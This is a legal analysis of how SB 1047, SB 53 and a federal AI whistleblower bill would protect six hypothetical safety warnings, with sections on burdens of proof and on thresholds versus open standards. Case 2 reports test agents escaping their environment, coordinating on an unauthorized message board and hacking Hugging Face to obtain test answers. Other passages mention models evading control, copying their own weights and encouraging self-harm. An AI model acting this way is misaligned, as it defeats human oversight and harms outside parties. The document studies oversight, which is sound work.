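Suppose a company lays off 40 people, including an evaluator who reported the 2% risk two weeks earlier. The evaluator finds a message in which a manager complains about the report and asks to add the evaluator to the layoff list. That is good evidence that the report was a contributing factor in the evaluator's layoff. But the company will probably win if it can produce a list from before the report that already includes the evaluator.

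Employers sometimes meet the higher standard. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), an employee said the county had retaliated after she complained about being assigned work below her job classification. The county won without a trial because it had strong evidence that she had been insubordinate, disrespectful and dishonest, as LCW's *County Defeats Whistleblower Claim That Employee Was Working Below Her Classification* explains. An AI researcher who shouts at managers about safety may give the company a similar defense, even if the warning is reasonable.

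SB 1047 had no rule of this kind. Employees could have asked a court for a temporary order to stop retaliation, and those who reported a violation could have sued under Section 1102.5 and relied on Section 1102.6. But it is unclear which burdens of proof would have applied to a report of a danger that involved no violation.

The federal bill adopts the contributing-factor standard, which Gitau and colleagues praise, only for complaints to the Labor Department. Its rules for lawsuits in federal court cover jury trials and deadlines but don't mention the burden of proof. An employer could therefore argue that the words "because of" in the ban on retaliation require the worker to prove that the firing wouldn't have happened without the report. The Supreme Court has often read those words that way in other employment laws.

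A worker could reply that the burden shouldn't change just because the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide. Congress could settle the matter by requiring courts to apply the same burdens, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly does.

Even the lower standard can be difficult to meet, because the company controls most of the evidence about its own decision. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal presumption of retaliation, modelled on California's SB 497, that would apply if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could rebut it. Section 1107.1 contains no such presumption, so a covered employee who loses their job days after reporting a danger can use the timing as evidence but may need more to win.

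## How would each definition treat the same six warnings?

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer in California has reasonable grounds for a warning and sends it to an official who may receive it under every text. The company's models exceed every computing threshold. Since the reporter and their level of certainty also stay the same, whether the warning is protected depends on how each text defines danger.

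The table's three middle columns show whether each text would protect the warning even if nobody had broken a law. A result is "clear" if the opposing side could win only with a strained reading of the text, and "arguable" if a judge could reasonably decide either way. The last column lists violations that the same facts might also reveal.

| Warning | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Possible violation |
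|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can use a released model for damaging cyberattacks | Arguable, strong | Arguable, weak | Clear yes | Misreported test results; breach of the company's SB 53 framework |
| 2. A model could leave its test environment | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, strong if managers ignored earlier signs | Breach of the framework |
| 3. Thieves could easily copy the model's weights | Arguable | Arguable, weak | Clear yes, if the model is state of the art | Breach of the framework's security practices |
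| 4. A chatbot harms many users separately | Arguable, weak | Clear no | Arguable, strong | Chatbot and consumer protection laws |
| 5. Staff believe an unreleased model is unsafe | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Breach of SB 53's rules on internal use |
| 6. The next training run might end in loss of control | Clear no | Clear no | Clear no | Usually none |

### 1. A model that people can use for cyberattacks

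In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company releases a model with weak safeguards and publicly misstates its test results. People could use the model for cyberattacks that cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage.

The federal bill would clearly protect the researcher. The test identifies a substantial and specific danger, and it doesn't matter that a person directs the attacks. The company would struggle to argue that weak safeguards and a false public statement were an appropriate response. This is an easy case because Bullock and Arnold wrote the example to show what the bill would add to existing law.

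Under SB 1047, the researcher would have had a good but not certain argument. The bill covered attacks directed by humans, since it was enough for a model to give "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure. The $500 million threshold was harder to meet, but the bill referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", so the researcher could have added several attacks together. For example, thirteen attacks costing $40 million each would have totaled $520 million.

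SB 53 probably treats those thirteen attacks as separate incidents. A single attack would have to do more than 25 times as much damage to pass the $1 billion threshold. The researcher could argue that one attack on a power grid might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but would also have to show that the model could carry it out without meaningful human supervision. That claim could succeed if the tests showed a model working alone for hours after a short instruction, but would probably fail if a hacker had to guide each step.

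The company's false statement might not solve the researcher's problem. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that the danger it hid was too small, or too closely directed by humans, to be a catastrophic risk. The limits on the danger clause would then also limit the rule against false statements.

Two other rules in California's SB 53 are more useful here. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, and may not make false statements about its compliance with its own framework. If the company ran the cyberattack test under its framework, the researcher could report that the published summary was wrong. Any other employee could do the same under Section 1102.5.

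The researcher should also check exactly what the framework promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan reported, the watchdog alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without safeguards to stop the model itself from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. Those safeguards were not aimed at human hackers, so a company could keep a promise to use them and still release the model in the hypothetical.

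### 2. A model that could leave its test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The test used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that the company had not released. Arnold and Llerena explain that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

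Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The immediate consequences were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

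Someone at OpenAI could realistically have given a warning. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. That was about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A researcher who reported in June that agents were communicating without permission, and that the company's monitoring had not stopped them, would have had specific evidence.

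Under SB 53, the evidence from May would have helped show that a worse attack, such as one on a hospital, was foreseeable. It would have done much less to show whether an escape could hurt more than 50 people, so the result is only arguable.

It is also unclear whether a weak test environment violates SB 53. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from "internal use", including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer could argue that testing a model isn't using it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI thought the existing duties left a gap. But if a developer's framework makes specific promises about test security, the developer would still be bound by them.

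State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he may well be right about incident reporting. The bill would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about certain safety incidents, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, or a critical failure of the controls on it. The incident did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. If the events of late May met that test and OpenAI had not reported them, the researcher could have reported that failure as a violation.

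Without a violation, the researcher would have had to show an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage or a comparable harm. This would have been somewhat easier than satisfying SB 53, because a judge deciding whether a risk is unreasonable can consider how easily the company could have secured the test. Checking the environment would have taken an afternoon, which is reasonable to ask even if an attack on a hospital was unlikely.

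The federal bill has no casualty threshold, so the researcher's claim would depend mainly on how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have continued "business as usual" despite warning signs. If managers knew about the message board and kept running similar tests without better monitoring, the researcher would have a strong claim. But if the security team was already rebuilding the environment, the company could argue that it had responded appropriately.

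Little public evidence exists on this point. METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups that OpenAI let investigate, agreed not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They also examined only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. An employee might therefore have been the only realistic source of the information needed to decide the claim.

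Days after OpenAI's breakout, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones, according to The Next Web. Mission Local adds that the two companies' AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems. A model could also reach an outside system without breaking out, for example if testers told it that it was in a simulation but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

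A researcher who noticed the mistake before the test could give a very precise warning. But the model wouldn't need to escape from anything, so SB 53's item on "evading the control" of a developer fits this example less well than it fits the OpenAI incident. The item on unsupervised cyberattacks fits better. The company could reply that its testers told the model to attack, but the researcher could point out that nobody would be supervising an attack on a real company. The researcher would still have to show that the harm could pass the threshold.

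### 3. Poor protection of model weights

Suppose former contractors can still log in to the system that stores a leading model's weights. The researcher has no evidence that anyone has copied the weights.

The federal bill clearly covers this, because its security item protects reports of lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art technology. If the weights belonged to an older model, the researcher would have to use the bill's danger item instead. That would require a reasonable belief that the theft would endanger the public or national security and that the company had responded badly.

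SB 53's danger clause is much less useful, because the act leaves theft by humans off its list of catastrophic risks. The researcher would have to describe what could follow the theft, such as a criminal group using the stolen model to make a chemical weapon. This argument is possible because "storage" of a model is one of the activities that can contribute to a catastrophe, but the company would reply that it depends on too many uncertain steps.

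The result could be different if the model itself were likely to copy its weights to an outside server. It would then be evading its developer's control, which is on the list. The researcher would still have to connect the escape to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The researcher should report a violation if possible. A large developer must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", and it must comply with that framework. If the developer promises to close old accounts within a day, a list of old accounts still open after a day proves the breach. If it promises only "industry-standard security", the researcher may need an expert to say what that means.

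SB 1047 would have made the violation easier to show because it set its own security standard. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to reasonably protect against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. Leaving former contractors' logins open would almost certainly have violated that requirement. The researcher could have reported this without arguing about critical harm, and so would have had little need for the bill's danger clause.

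### 4. A chatbot that harms many users separately

Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users encourages some vulnerable people to hurt themselves, and one user in a million suffers a serious injury as a result. That is 100 serious injuries, about twice SB 53's threshold, but each happens in a different conversation.

SB 53 clearly doesn't cover the danger, because no single incident injures more than one person and encouraging self-harm is not among the kinds of conduct it lists. The company's duties under it also concern catastrophic risk, so the researcher would usually have no violation of the act to report.

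The researcher might be able to report a violation of another law. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Any employee can report a breach of this requirement under Section 1102.5. False claims about the chatbot's safety could also violate consumer protection law. But if the company follows a protocol that doesn't work well and says nothing misleading about it, the danger may be lawful.

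The researcher would have had a slightly stronger case under SB 1047. It covered mass casualties caused by a model that acts with limited oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. Deliberately encouraging someone to commit suicide is a crime in California, and the bill didn't require the casualties to come from a single incident. Still, "mass casualties" usually suggests many victims at once, and the rest of the definition concerned weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A judge would probably have hesitated to extend it to a product that harms people one at a time.

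The federal bill protects this warning best of the three. *Chambers* supports the researcher because the traffic accidents on the parkway were also separate events that each hurt a few people. Like Chambers, a researcher with records of harmful conversations could point to past harm and name its cause. The researcher's case is strong but not certain, because the company could dispute that the chatbot caused the injuries or argue that it had responded with warnings and hotline messages.

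Disputes of this kind already occur. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after the executive objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections, and the executive denies the misconduct the company alleged. Whatever the reason for the firing, a concern about one product's effects on children would be very hard to fit into SB 53's danger clause.

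### 5. Staff who believe an unreleased model is unsafe

Suppose many employees believe that their company's strongest internal model is too unsafe to release, because it was hard to control in internal tests.

A report that "most of the team thinks this model is unsafe" would probably not qualify under any of the three texts. Colleagues' agreement is only weak support for a belief, and it doesn't identify a danger. The researcher would need to describe what the model did in the tests behind the belief, which controls failed, and what could happen if the model did the same thing outside a test.

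With that evidence, SB 53 could apply before any release, because it covers development and internal use. A model that is hard to control fits the item on evading control. The company would probably argue that an unreleased model doesn't endanger the public. The researcher could answer that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was also unreleased.

The researcher may also find a violation in how the company uses the model. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". If engineers already use the model for most of their coding and nobody carried out the promised review, any employee can report the breach.

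Companies can more easily avoid the duty to send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use. The duty applies to "any assessment" but doesn't itself specify what an assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only an assessment triggers a duty to report, a company has a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. A researcher who knows that managers cancelled an assessment would have to show that the framework required it.

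Under SB 1047, using such a model for ordinary work could have been illegal, so a researcher whose colleagues were writing code with it could have reported both a danger and a violation. If the company had only tested the model, the researcher would have had to rely on the danger clause.

Under the federal bill, unlike the two California texts, a company could counter a researcher's claim by arguing that it responded appropriately to the danger. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A researcher could cite OpenAI's own finding as excellent evidence of danger, but the company could cite the pause as an appropriate response. The researcher's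 claim would be much stronger if managers restarted the work before the controls were ready.

For the same reason, a decision not to release a model may weaken a federal claim even when staff are right to be worried. The researcher would then have to show that the company's remaining uses of the model were dangerous and badly managed.

A later release can also make the worry easier to report. In September, Forlini reported the Midas Project's allegation that loss-of-control assessments were missing for the Astra models. If the framework required OpenAI to publish those assessments, a researcher who had doubted Astra's safety could have reported their absence without showing that the model was dangerous.

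### 6. A general fear about the next training run

Suppose the researcher believes that the next, larger training run will produce a model that escapes human control, because models keep becoming more capable and nobody knows how to align them reliably. Many experts share this fear, and it may be correct.

None of the texts would protect the warning. The federal bill and SB 53 both require a specific danger, and the researcher has not identified a defect in the planned run, a safeguard that will fail or a way the loss of control would hurt people. SB 1047 required the researcher to believe that a model "poses" an unreasonable risk, which is hard to say of a model that doesn't exist yet.

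In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders asked Washington for a way to slow the race between companies, according to The Next Web. The federal bill wouldn't protect this request even if it went to members of Congress, who can receive protected reports, because the request isn't information about a company's failure to respond to a specific danger.

The researcher could improve the warning by tying it to the company's plans. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. If managers decided to start that run with the same monitoring that had missed the message board, the researcher could name the run, the faulty safeguard and an earlier failure of that safeguard. That warning would resemble case 2, and its protection would be arguable under all three texts.

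SB 1047 would also have let researchers report some problems before training began. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down promptly. A researcher who knew the company had no working shutdown procedure could have reported that violation without predicting what the model would do. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so the researcher could report a missing shutdown procedure as a violation only if the company's framework promised one.

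### Which warnings each text misses

SB 53's danger clause misses more of the six warnings than any other definition. It excludes harm spread across many users and does little to help people who report stolen weights or attacks that humans closely direct. In several cases, the researcher would do better to report a violation, but that depends on what the company has promised. A violation also gives the Attorney General more to act on, since a large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

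SB 1047 would have left out fewer dangers but given the researcher little certainty. Its danger clause does not clearly cover any of the six warnings, because "unreasonable risk", "mass casualties" and "comparable severity" are all open to dispute. Its duties on security, shutdown and internal use would often have mattered more, because workers could have reported violations of them before anyone was hurt.

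The federal bill doesn't cover dangers that a company seems to be handling, including some it is handling badly in ways the researcher can't see. This gap matters most for unreleased models, where the company can cite its own precautions and few outsiders can check them.

None of the three texts covers the earliest warnings. A researcher gains protection as evidence about a particular model accumulates, but by then the company has usually trained the model and may already be using it.

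## Should the danger be defined by a fixed threshold or an open standard?

SB 53 leaves out many serious warnings because its definition covers only harms that meet a numerical threshold and come from a short list of causes. The federal phrase "substantial and specific danger" covers more of them, but a worker who relies on it has to guess how a judge will interpret it. Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards.

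A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. The legislature decides in advance which speeds are illegal, and a driver only has to read the sign. A law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what was reasonable for the road and weather. People can follow rules without much legal advice, but rules give bad results in cases the drafters didn't foresee. Standards can fit those cases, but they leave people unsure what the law allows.

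Drafters usually do best with a fixed rule when the same situation will come up thousands of times and they understand it well. AI dangers meet neither condition, because few workers will sue over them and experts still disagree about which are real. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an international expert report on the resulting "evidence dilemma," in which early precautions may prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

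The case for a fixed threshold is stronger because vague wording harms workers more than companies, although companies complain about it more. If neither can tell in advance whether the law protects a report, the company can avoid liability by not punishing the worker, but the worker's only safe option is silence.

### A number that nobody can calculate

A speed limit works because cars have speedometers. AI workers have nothing similar for casualties.

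People on both sides of the debate over SB 53's whistleblower rules found the bill's definition unclear, even though it contained two numbers, 50 casualties and $1 billion. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked for a "brightline threshold". Luskin, who wants broader protection, also finds the threshold ambiguous. She asks whether it covers human error or a design vulnerability, and expects companies to litigate each qualifying phrase.

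Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could attack a regional power grid without supervision. The attack might destroy anywhere from 20 to 500 large transformers, each costing $4 million to $10 million, so the damage would be between $80 million and $5 billion. If the legislature halved SB 53's threshold to $500 million, the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the damage would exceed it. A lower threshold protects more reports, but it often doesn't make it easier to tell whether a danger qualifies.

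SB 53 requires only a "material" risk of passing the threshold and sets no minimum probability, so its definition works as an open standard with a minimum size of harm.

In its comments on an early draft, AIWI asked what would happen to a worker who had reasonable cause to expect only $500 million in damage. The enacted danger clause protects that worker only if the danger also threatens more than 50 casualties. AIWI added that something catastrophic may at first just "look odd" to a researcher, who can't then estimate the damage. It proposed an advisory service to help workers judge the size of a risk before they report it, with protection for consulting the service. This would help inexperienced workers, though the advisers would often be missing the same data as the workers.

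A numerical threshold is more useful for extreme cases such as an engineered pandemic, which plainly exceeds it. Under an open standard, a company could try to argue that the danger wasn't big enough.

Open phrases can also become clearer as courts apply them. Gitau and colleagues cite three decades of case law as a reason to use the federal phrase without additions. This case law gives the federal phrase an advantage over a new one, even though the cases concern roads and land mines. But AI disputes may add to the case law slowly, because many employment claims end in private settlements that set no precedent.

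### What employers fear

The industry's published objections to danger-based protection are fairly thin. When the three associations objected to SB 53 over trade secrets, they were referring to the documents that companies must publish or send to the state, not to whistleblowers. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says in a heading that the federal bill would "cast a wide net", but the text below it lists who may receive a report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of an early version of SB 53. Employers still have several reasonable concerns.

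The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would put trade secrets at risk. A company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's model weights and algorithms, so developers would have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

Both harms depend on who receives the information, so a narrow definition of danger does little to prevent them. An employee who reports a risk of 60 deaths may reveal the same secrets as one who reports a risk of 40. If the law protects only reports to government officials, lawyers and certain people inside the company, it doesn't protect an employee who tells a competitor, however broadly it defines danger. Legislators can therefore address much of the concern about secrets by limiting who can receive protected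 reports.

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, develop this reply. A worker can often describe a test result without explaining how the company trained the model. If the worker needs a secret as evidence, they can give it only to the authorities. Wilson and colleagues cite a federal safety rule on hazardous chemicals, which requires employers to share trade secrets for incident investigations and compliance audits but lets them ask for confidentiality agreements. They also propose extending the existing trade secret immunity, which covers suspected lawbreaking, to information about significant risks to public welfare.

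They add that few whistleblowers have harmed a company by revealing its secrets. In the examples they know of, such as Theranos, whose blood tests didn't work, the secret was part of the wrongdoing. This is weak evidence, because a company that loses a secret has good reason not to publicize it.

Limiting who can receive reports also has drawbacks. Government offices can be hacked, and the three associations warned that California would need strong safeguards for the companies' own risk summaries. If the list of recipients is short, a worker can lose protection by choosing the wrong office. And if the right office ignores a report, the worker may have nowhere else to take it.

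Two papers from July 2026 give different advice about protecting public disclosure, although Abra Ganz and Karl Koch co-wrote both. Gitau and colleagues would protect workers who go public if official channels have failed, if they reasonably believe those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if they face an imminent and serious danger, but would exclude classified information. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, advise against protecting public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States. That overstates the novelty, since federal employees can already report dangers to the press. But a law that defined danger broadly and also protected public disclosure would revive the trade secret objection, so legislators who want both would need strict conditions like those Gitau and colleagues propose.

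Employers also worry about disgruntled staff. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found signs of a grudge in at least 10 of their 30 cases and signs of a moral motive in at least 26, so at least six whistleblowers showed signs of both (26 + 10 − 30 = 6). The sample consists of people whose reports succeeded, so someone with a grudge can still give a valid warning. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting disclosures regardless of motive, because employers frequently use mixed motives to defeat valid claims. A casualty threshold wouldn't screen out spiteful reports, since an angry employee can allege 1,000 deaths as easily as ten. Requiring a reasonable belief would screen out more of them, because the employee has to have evidence.

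A worker might also present a policy disagreement as a danger. For instance, a researcher who opposes releasing model weights could describe every release as a threat to public safety. Limiting who can receive disclosures doesn't solve this problem. The three associations are right that people in research often disagree about what is risky, but a numerical threshold doesn't resolve the disagreement. Two researchers who can't agree on whether a model could help make a weapon won't agree on whether it threatens 50 people. It is more useful to require the worker to identify a specific defect or test result, as the federal phrase already does.

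The last worry is that agencies will receive too many reports. Beri and Baker note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and that critics estimate only 30 to 50 staff sort them, which is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. But the SEC covers a huge industry and pays for successful tips, while SB 53 and the federal AI bill offer no reward. AIWI estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would be in a position to report under the early draft of SB 53. If 5% of 2,000 people reported each year, California would receive 100 reports a year.

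This reply is weaker for the federal bill, which covers almost any business that uses AI. But Congress can protect a report without requiring anyone to investigate it, so an agency short of experts could still rank the reports it receives.

### Whistleblowers without rules

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represented the social media whistleblower Frances Haugen, supports whistleblower protection and testified for an unsuccessful Colorado bill that would have covered "reasonable public safety or security concerns", a very open standard. But in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), Alexander objects to using whistleblower protection as a substitute for regulation. Alexander argues that if Congress protects whistleblowers and does nothing else, individual employees become the only obstacle to an industry that has invested more than $100 billion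 in building products quickly. Alexander calls this unfair and potentially dangerous, and wants clear regulation as well.

The objection is good, but it doesn't favor a narrow definition of danger. When a legislature writes few rules, workers have few violations to report, so they depend more on danger-based protection. The objection applies more to what happens after the report. An official who learns of a lawful danger may have no power to stop it, and Ganz and Koch think having an agency with the power to act matters as much as the protections.

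Gitau and colleagues present protected public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could innovate freely while insiders alerted the public if risks arose. Alexander would probably reject this argument. The approach would cost companies little, but it relies on someone noticing the danger in time and being willing to risk their career to report it.

Aviation has detailed safety rules and its own whistleblower statute, yet Wilson and colleagues report that the Labor Department's investigation of Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's case took nearly four years. AI workers with broad protection but no safety rules to support it could wait as long, and their reports might lead to nothing.

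Even with rules, a danger clause would be necessary, because legislators will always miss some dangers, especially in a field that changes this fast. The Great American AI Act draft would leave workers who report those dangers unprotected.

### Alternative wordings

AIWI suggested lowering SB 53's threshold and, if the list of causes stayed, adding a catch-all for any danger above the threshold. Ganz and Koch prefer an open standard like New York's but would accept SB 53's numbers without its list of causes, which would have much the same effect as AIWI's catch-all.

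Gitau and colleagues and the Institute for Law & AI would use the federal phrase and add national security to it. The Institute would also cover "potential" dangers, which might help workers who report unlikely disasters. Wilson and colleagues would go further and protect reports of a "significant risk to public welfare", including harm to individuals and the environment.

Not all advocates think the federal bill needs rewording. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* calls it a "best-practices whistleblower bill".

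The table compares these proposals on three cases, assuming that the worker has good evidence in each. Two come from the debate. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a model that gives terrorists extremely effective guidance on building and using conventional explosives, and AIWI imagines a model that causes tremendous damage by mismanaging an electricity grid. The third, added here, is a defect that seriously injures people one at a time.

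| Wording | Help with conventional explosives | Mismanaged grid | Separate injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 with a lower threshold | No | Probably not | No, unless one injury is enough |
| SB 53's threshold with a catch-all | Yes, if one attack could pass it | Yes, if one failure could pass it | No |
| "Substantial and specific danger" | Probably | Probably | Arguable, but strong |
| "Significant risk to public welfare" | Yes | Yes | Probably |

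Lowering the casualty threshold helps least, because SB 53 would still exclude the explosives, which aren't chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The catch-all would cover them, but the worker would still have to estimate the size of a single incident.

"Significant risk to public welfare" is the broadest wording and the least predictable. It drops the word "specific", so it might protect a researcher who warns that the next training run could end in loss of control. It would also protect more disagreements about policy, and no body of case law shows which disclosures a judge would protect.

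Wilson and colleagues would also protect reports that a company has broken its public commitments. This should give companies less reason to avoid making commitments than the policy-only law that Bullock and Arnold criticized, because employees could report dangers even at a company that had made no commitments.

Legislators could make an open phrase more predictable by adding examples. Wilson and colleagues do this by stating that protected disclosures include information about the release of models with hazardous capabilities. Unlike SB 53's list of causes, a list of examples need not exclude what it leaves out. Judges sometimes read a general phrase as covering only things similar to the examples beside it, so the statute should state that the list is incomplete.

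A number can work the same way. A statute could protect reports of any "substantial and specific danger" and add that a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries always counts as substantial. A worker who feared a pandemic would then know that the danger was substantial enough, and one who feared 40 deaths could still rely on the open phrase. The statute would also need to cover unlikely disasters, perhaps by stating that a danger can be specific despite a low probability if the worker identifies the defect and explains how it could cause harm. If the statute also limits who can receive reports, this is probably the best compromise, though courts would still have to decide the harder cases below the number.

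### Does broader protection lead to more reports?

There is little evidence on this question. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each one, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organization and the disclosure. They give many results as ranges because they couldn't establish every fact. For example, fear of retaliation was a deterrent in 13 cases and its role was unclear in another 12, so the share lies between 43% and 83%.

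Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was about as common a deterrent as fear of retaliation, at 40–83%. Better wording can reduce the fear of retaliation, but it can't give an agency the staff or powers to respond. If workers expect the state to ignore their reports, a broader definition of danger may produce few extra disclosures.

Beri and Baker's study doesn't test whether definitions matter, because it doesn't compare people covered by broad laws with people covered by narrow ones. It also includes only people who spoke up, whereas a wording change would mainly affect people who are undecided. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only successful and mostly famous cases. The most common kinds of wrongdoing in these cases were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%), where a whistleblower can often point to a broken rule.

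Other evidence has similar limits. Ganz and Koch cite an estimate that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. That suggests insiders are valuable sources, but fraud is already illegal, so the figures are little evidence of how often insiders would reveal lawful dangers. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who didn't know that any government channel existed and thought that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A better-worded law can't help workers who have never heard of it, but one employee's answer doesn't show how common this is.

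New York extended its protection to reports of lawful dangers in 2022, and Illinois did so in 2025. Researchers could compare reports there before and after the change with reports from states that kept their laws the same. This would be hard to do well because companies rarely publish internal reports, and court records mostly show workers who suffered retaliation, not those who reported safely. California will publish annual figures on reports from covered employees from 2027, but there will be no earlier baseline. SB 53 also introduced new duties for companies at the same time as its danger clause, which would make the clause's effect hard to isolate.
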